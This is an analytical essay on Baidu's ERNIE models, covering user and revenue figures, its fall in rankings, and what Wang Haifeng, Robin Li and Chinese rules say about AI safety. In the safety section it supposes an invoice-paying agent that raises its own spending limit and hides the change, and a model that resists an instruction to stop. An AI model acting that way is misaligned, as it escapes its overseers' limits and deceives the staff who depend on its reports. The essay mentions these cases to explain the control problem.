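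The user figures have a similar problem. ERNIE Bot passed 100 million users in December 2023 and 200 million in April 2024, as TechNode (2024) reported, and Wang gave 430 million that November. These are totals since the launch, so they include people who tried the chatbot once. Daily calls are a better measure of activity, and they rose from 500 million in June 2024 to more than 1.5 billion in November. (Liu's article has 500 million daily "users" in July, but Chen (2024), in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*, correctly has requests.)

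By 2026 Baidu's chatbot had fallen far behind its rivals. Wang Yuanlei cites a ranking by the research firm QuestMobile of stand-alone AI apps in China by monthly users in June 2026, in which ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. ERNIE wasn't in the top ten, even though the tenth app had only 6.2 million. The ranking excludes people who get ERNIE's answers through Baidu's search engine, so it understates how many use the model, but it's still a poor result for a company that had 430 million sign-ups.

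### AI revenue

Baidu disclosed its AI revenue for the first time in November 2025. It was nearly 10 billion yuan for the third quarter, up more than 50% from a year earlier, according to TechNode (2025). For all of 2025, it was 40 billion yuan, or 31% of total revenue.

In the first quarter of 2026, Baidu's AI revenue reached 13.6 billion yuan, or 52% of what the company calls its general business, which excludes the video company iQiyi. It fell to 12.5 billion in the second quarter, as Zhitongcaijing's *AI continues to account for more than half of revenue* (2026) reported, and rose to 13.2 billion in the third. AI revenue is well above its 2025 level but has not grown since the start of the year.

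Kuaima Caimei's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a critical article on the latest results, breaks down the year's growth:

| AI revenue, billion yuan | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 9.6 | 13.2 |

Cloud infrastructure accounts for all of the growth, much of it from renting out AI chips, where revenue rose 191%. Revenue from applications, which Li had called the whole point of AI, didn't grow. He has said that computing power is an input and doesn't measure value, and that applications will earn more than computing power or tokens in the long run.

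Revenue from outside customers who pay for tokens on Qianfan would be a more direct test of Wang's argument, since it shows whether companies want models from a central supplier. It rose 1,159% in the year to the third quarter, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), but in August Shen had said that this business was still a relatively small part of the cloud total. The token figure also doesn't separate ERNIE from other developers' models. In October, Yicai reported an IDC finding that Alibaba Cloud leads the Chinese market for access to language models with a 46.6% share.

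Meanwhile, Baidu's online marketing revenue fell 22% in a year, to 11.9 billion yuan, and the Baidu app lost 104 million of its 708 million monthly users. Baidu blamed the economy and competition, and said it was putting the quality of AI search ahead of short-term income. Kuaima Caimei adds that when an AI answer appears at the top of the page, people have less reason to click on the advertisements below it. Baidu's AI may therefore be reducing the company's advertising revenue as well as bringing in new revenue.

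### What became of the early lead

In a 2023 talk, Baidu compared the launch of ERNIE Bot to the sprinter Liu Changchun's appearance at the 1932 Olympics, where he was China's only competitor. China won its first gold medal 52 years later, and Baidu hoped to make comparable progress in 52 weeks, according to BestHub's *Insights into Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model*.

ERNIE 5.0, with 2.4 trillion parameters, came out in January 2026. Version 5.1 followed in May and ranked first among Chinese models and fourth in the world for search on LMArena, a site where people vote on competing answers. (The digest on Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026) omits "search" and calls 5.1 the top Chinese model on LMArena, a much bigger claim.) Ziniu News's *百度世界2026发布多项AI成果，李彦宏：AI下一幕是“智能组织”* (2026) reported that Baidu released a preview of ERNIE 5.5 Flash in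 November. The model has 280 billion parameters but uses only 5% of them for each token, to keep inference costs low.

But Ren Xueyun (2026), in *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？*, observed in July that people comparing Chinese models now rarely mentioned ERNIE Bot alongside Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. On the August call, Baidu's management admitted to missteps and said it was confident of getting ERNIE back into the first tier of foundation models, which implies that ERNIE had dropped out of it.

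Baidu can still make a reasonable case for its strategy. Its cloud infrastructure revenue nearly doubled in a year, and Shen said in August that the business had become more profitable. According to the sponsored article on Caixin's website, Baidu's three largest chip-rental customers renewed this year with multi-year contracts. Baidu can profit from customers who don't choose ERNIE, and it is in a better position today than a company that had relied entirely on a chatbot would be.

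Investors are unconvinced. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell to a record low on 17 November, the day after the third-quarter results, at a price that valued the company at less than its reported cash and investments. A shortage of AI chips could also explain the cloud growth in those results. Shen himself expects supply in China to stay tight for some time, and almost anyone with chips to rent can find customers in such a market. Baidu's early investment in chips has paid off, but the company has lost its early lead in models, and there is little sign so far that industry wants Baidu to be its model foundry.

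Li now plans to pursue both frontier models and models designed for particular applications. According to China Science Daily, Jia Lei presented two application-specific models at Baidu World on 12 November 2026. One is a fast reasoning model that Baidu first developed for its own search engine, and the other is a video model that gives characters detailed facial expressions. Li also compared AI to electricity, as Wang had in 2024, but drew a different lesson. He said AI hadn't yet produced the expected economic gains because companies had installed the new motor without redesigning the factory.

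## What Wang said about safety

None of the available press reports of Wang's July 2023 speech contains a safety claim by him. Pandaily's article mentions better security and "content safety" in ERNIE 3.5, but those are Robin Li's words from June. uSMART's digest doesn't mention safety. All the reports are short, so Wang may have discussed safety and the reporters left it out.

"Safety" can also mean at least three different things. An AI agent that pays a company's invoices could fail at any of them:

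- Content safety means keeping unlawful, false or harmful material out of a system's output. The agent fails if it sends a supplier a letter with an invented accusation of fraud.
- Reliability means that the system does its job properly, even in unusual conditions. The agent fails if it pays 99 invoices correctly and sends the hundredth payment to the wrong account.
- Control means that people can set limits on a capable system, correct it and stop it. The agent fails if it raises its own spending limit to finish its work and hides the change from the staff.

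Progress on one of these doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A more capable agent may make fewer payment errors but be better at getting around its limits.

### Wang's own remarks

The closest Wang is known to have come to discussing safety at WAIC was in 2021, when he said that the purpose of AI was not to replace people. This was already company policy. According to Federated Hermes' *Baidu* (2025), an investor's account of its talks with the company, Baidu's 2020 report on its social and environmental record set out four principles of AI ethics proposed by Li. One was that AI should help people learn and grow instead of surpassing and replacing them. The principle does not cover how to keep AI within bounds.

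Wang's clearest statement on safety came in Beijing, at the World Science and Development Forum of 22–24 October 2024, where he attended a session on AI governance and international trust. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights from Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng*, he said that AI development should be "people-centric" and follow the principle of "AI for good". The remark is one sentence at the end of a text about agents, general intelligence and the uses of ERNIE. The exact wording may not be Wang's, because the text is a condensed English version of a Baidu post and its figure for ERNIE's daily output is about ten times the one in the press.

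Global Times' *Scientists, entrepreneurs from China and abroad discuss trends, challenges in AI industry* (2024), an independent report of the session, quotes Wang on what large models can do, on future Nobel Prizes and on the many uses for AI in China, but not on risk. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, warned that AI might surpass human intelligence and called for research into technical means of regulating it.

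Wang's two phrases were also standard official language by then. In July 2024 the state television programme *Focus Interview* showed the head of a government-backed AI institute using both at WAIC, and reported that a United Nations resolution proposed by China contained the same principle. Wang may well have meant what he said, but it is hard to tell from the phrases how he would put them into practice.

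His technical speeches are more informative. According to Huanqiu, he presented human feedback and reward models at Tsinghua in September 2023 as ways to improve ERNIE's general abilities. The same methods can make a model safer if the people who compare its answers prefer, for example, a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions. Huanqiu's account doesn't cover what Baidu's raters preferred.

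In April 2024 Wang explained how Baidu trained its agents. Huanqiu's *王海峰称百度500万AI人才培养目标已提前达成* (2024) lists three steps: fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, learning from preferences between possible decisions, and reinforcement learning from reflection on the results. Wang said the resulting model read manuals as a person would, learned to use tools and then used them to complete tasks. In a demonstration, an agent looked up the weather for a business trip, ran code to plot the temperatures and chose suitable clothes.

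Little can go wrong when an agent writes a packing list. But if an agent can run code and teach itself new tools, its owner has to decide which tools it may use and when it must ask permission. Wang doesn't discuss these questions of control in his reported remarks.

In September 2025 he announced ERNIE X1.1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Hong Kong news service 經濟通 (2025) reported that it improved on the previous version by 34.8% in factuality, 12.5% in following instructions and 9.6% in agent abilities, but did not name the tests. Factuality is part of content safety. Following instructions matters for reliability and, to some extent, for control, since a system that ignores instructions is hard to manage. Control still has to be tested separately, because a model can score well on ordinary instructions and resist an instruction to stop.

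Wang's known remarks therefore deal mostly with accuracy and reliability, and present both as qualities of a good product.

### Li and Baidu's policies

Li has said much more about policy. In March 2019 he told the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body, that the government should lead research into AI ethics, China Daily (2019) reported.

China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) reports that in Tianjin on 18 May 2023, Wang said the greatest danger to humanity was stagnation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. In Qufu on 26 June, he called for comprehensive laws and ethical standards and said developers should prioritize preventing risks (China Daily, 2023). These positions seem opposed but are compatible, because the mechanisms he proposed in Qufu would leave room to experiment, adapt and correct mistakes. That approach suits a chatbot, whose wrong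 answers are soon noticed and usually easy to fix, better than a system whose first serious mistake can't be undone.

The highest of Li's four principles is that AI should be "safe and controllable". Baidu highlighted this principle again in its 2022 ESG report, according to MarTech Series' *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*. The company had therefore named control as a goal before Wang's speech. In October 2023 it set up a technology ethics committee to "guide the practices of technology professionals", according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee*.

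Baidu published a fuller document, the Baidu AI Ethics Measures, in August 2024. Federated Hermes, which had been asking for published principles since 2019, welcomed the measures but suggested that Baidu also describe "no-go" areas, uses of AI whose risks would be unacceptable. The measures apparently had no such list, and without one outsiders can't easily tell what the highest principle rules out.

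In his most recent safety claim, on 17 November 2026, Li told an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation business summit that driverless taxis had a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Baidu's own taxis had driven more than 390 million km by the end of October. The report doesn't explain what Li counted, but he probably didn't count deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatality per 130 million km, so at that rate there would be only about three over the distance Baidu's taxis have driven, too few to establish a tenfold difference. A comparison of less serious accidents could be informative if it matched the roads, speeds and weather.

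Five days earlier, Li had introduced an exchange where customers can buy access to models from many suppliers. Baidu checks that each supplier provides the model it advertises, monitors the service and gives the supplier a credit rating, Xinhua reported. This protects buyers from fraud and breakdowns. At the same event, Li said that Baidu's daily active agents had risen from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year and now completed more than a million useful tasks a week. Staff could not review that many tasks one by one, so Baidu must rely on automatic limits and spot checks, whose quality matters more as the number of tasks grows.

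### Other speakers at the conference

Several speakers at WAIC in 2023 did talk about safety. Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had asked an early version of ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua University's school song, and it made them up. Zhang gave it the correct words, but it still got them wrong when he asked on later occasions, Wenhui Bao reported. He concluded that such models inevitably make mistakes, don't detect them and are hard to correct.

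A model's parameters don't change while people use it, so a user's correction affects only that conversation. Wang's search plugin was a partial remedy, because a chatbot that looks up a song's words each time will usually get them right. But searching doesn't explain why the model invented the wrong words. Zhang wanted a more fundamental solution, and thought researchers had to understand how the models work inside before China could build AI that was safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable.

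Yann LeCun of Meta said at the opening ceremony that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and useful, according to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023). Supporters of this view usually argue that many outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults. The main objection is that anyone can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Li's argument for closed models a year later was about their cost, so it didn't address LeCun's claim about safety.

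Elon Musk, who spoke at the same ceremony as Wang, said that very large numbers of computers with "superintelligence" would be more capable than people. He said this carried risks and called for oversight.

In 2024 Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented his "45-degree balance law" to the plenary session (Xinmin Evening News, 2024). On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, balanced progress follows the 45-degree line. Zhou was concerned that capability had run well ahead of safety. The law is hard to apply because the two axes have no common unit and nobody can calculate how much safety a given gain in capability requires. It still implies that developers who announce a more capable model should also report what they have done to make it safer.

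A forum on the opening day discussed how countries could guard against extreme risks from advanced AI, according to Wenhui Bao (2024). In his speech that day, Li called for more applications. The contrast was sharper by 2026. *Steering AI Toward Good and Strengthening the Foundations of Global Governance* (Huang, 2026) reports that a governance forum at WAIC on 17 July asked how people should live with machines that begin to think. At the conference the same day, IDC released its forecast of rapid growth in active agents.

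### Rules and promises

China published its Interim Measures for generative AI services on 13 July 2023, a week after Wang's speech. They require companies like Baidu to use lawfully obtained training data, prevent banned or discriminatory content, and take steps to make answers accurate. If a chatbot produces unlawful material, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

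Developers also have to register chatbots and image generators that are open to the public. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, compares registration to licensing and says it includes tests for content and discrimination. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval.

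These rules mainly cover content safety. They also exempt systems that a company uses but doesn't offer to the public, which would include many of the custom industrial models Wang wanted to build. A fault in one of those models would more likely be a reliability problem, such as a bad production schedule.

WAIC issued the Shanghai Declaration in July 2024 as a political statement that doesn't bind companies. It calls on countries to share research resources, help transfer technology, distribute AI infrastructure fairly and avoid technological barriers, according to a Xinhua commentary. Its safety section calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The emphasis on sharing reflects a broad idea of governance. Wenhui Bao (2024) argued that the most urgent task was to stop developing countries from falling behind.

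Baidu made more specific promises in December 2024, when it became one of the first 17 companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, have specialists try to make models misbehave before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limitations. They also promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots and share the findings. That promise concerns control, but it covers research and doesn't require a company to hold back a dangerous system.

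The commitments closely resemble those that a mostly Western group of companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds the Chinese text more thorough on data and infrastructure. The Seoul text concentrates on having signatories define risks they won't accept and decide in advance what to do if a model comes too close to them. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. MiniMax and 01.ai followed in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), whose list of new signatories doesn't include Baidu.

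### Two explanations for Wang's emphasis

One explanation is that a chief technology officer presents products and leaves policy to others. Li had spoken about AI ethics at WAIC in 2018 and to the national advisory body the following year, which supports this. Wang mostly spoke to audiences who wanted to know what ERNIE could do, but if Global Times reported him fairly, he also kept to that subject at a session on governance. Zhou heads a laboratory that builds large models and still made safety the subject of a keynote, though the laboratory is state-backed and had less need to win customers.

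The other explanation is that Baidu treated safety mainly as legal compliance. This fits its chatbot fairly well. When Li praised ERNIE 3.5's content safety in June 2023, the government had already published a draft of the new rules, and Baidu needed permission to open ERNIE Bot to the public. Even the voluntary commitments may be partly early compliance. The alliance behind them takes guidance from the industry ministry, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier pledges led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

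Compliance explains less about the rest of Baidu's business. The company's four principles are older than the 2023 rules, and passengers won't use a driverless taxi unless it is safe. Accurate answers help sell a chatbot regardless of what the regulator requires.

The division of labour between Wang and Li better explains Wang's own speeches, especially as the reports of them are so short. It doesn't explain why Li, who did speak about policy, said so little about control beyond naming it as a principle. Baidu has promised to study the control of agents and publish the results, which would be better evidence of its priorities than either man's speeches.
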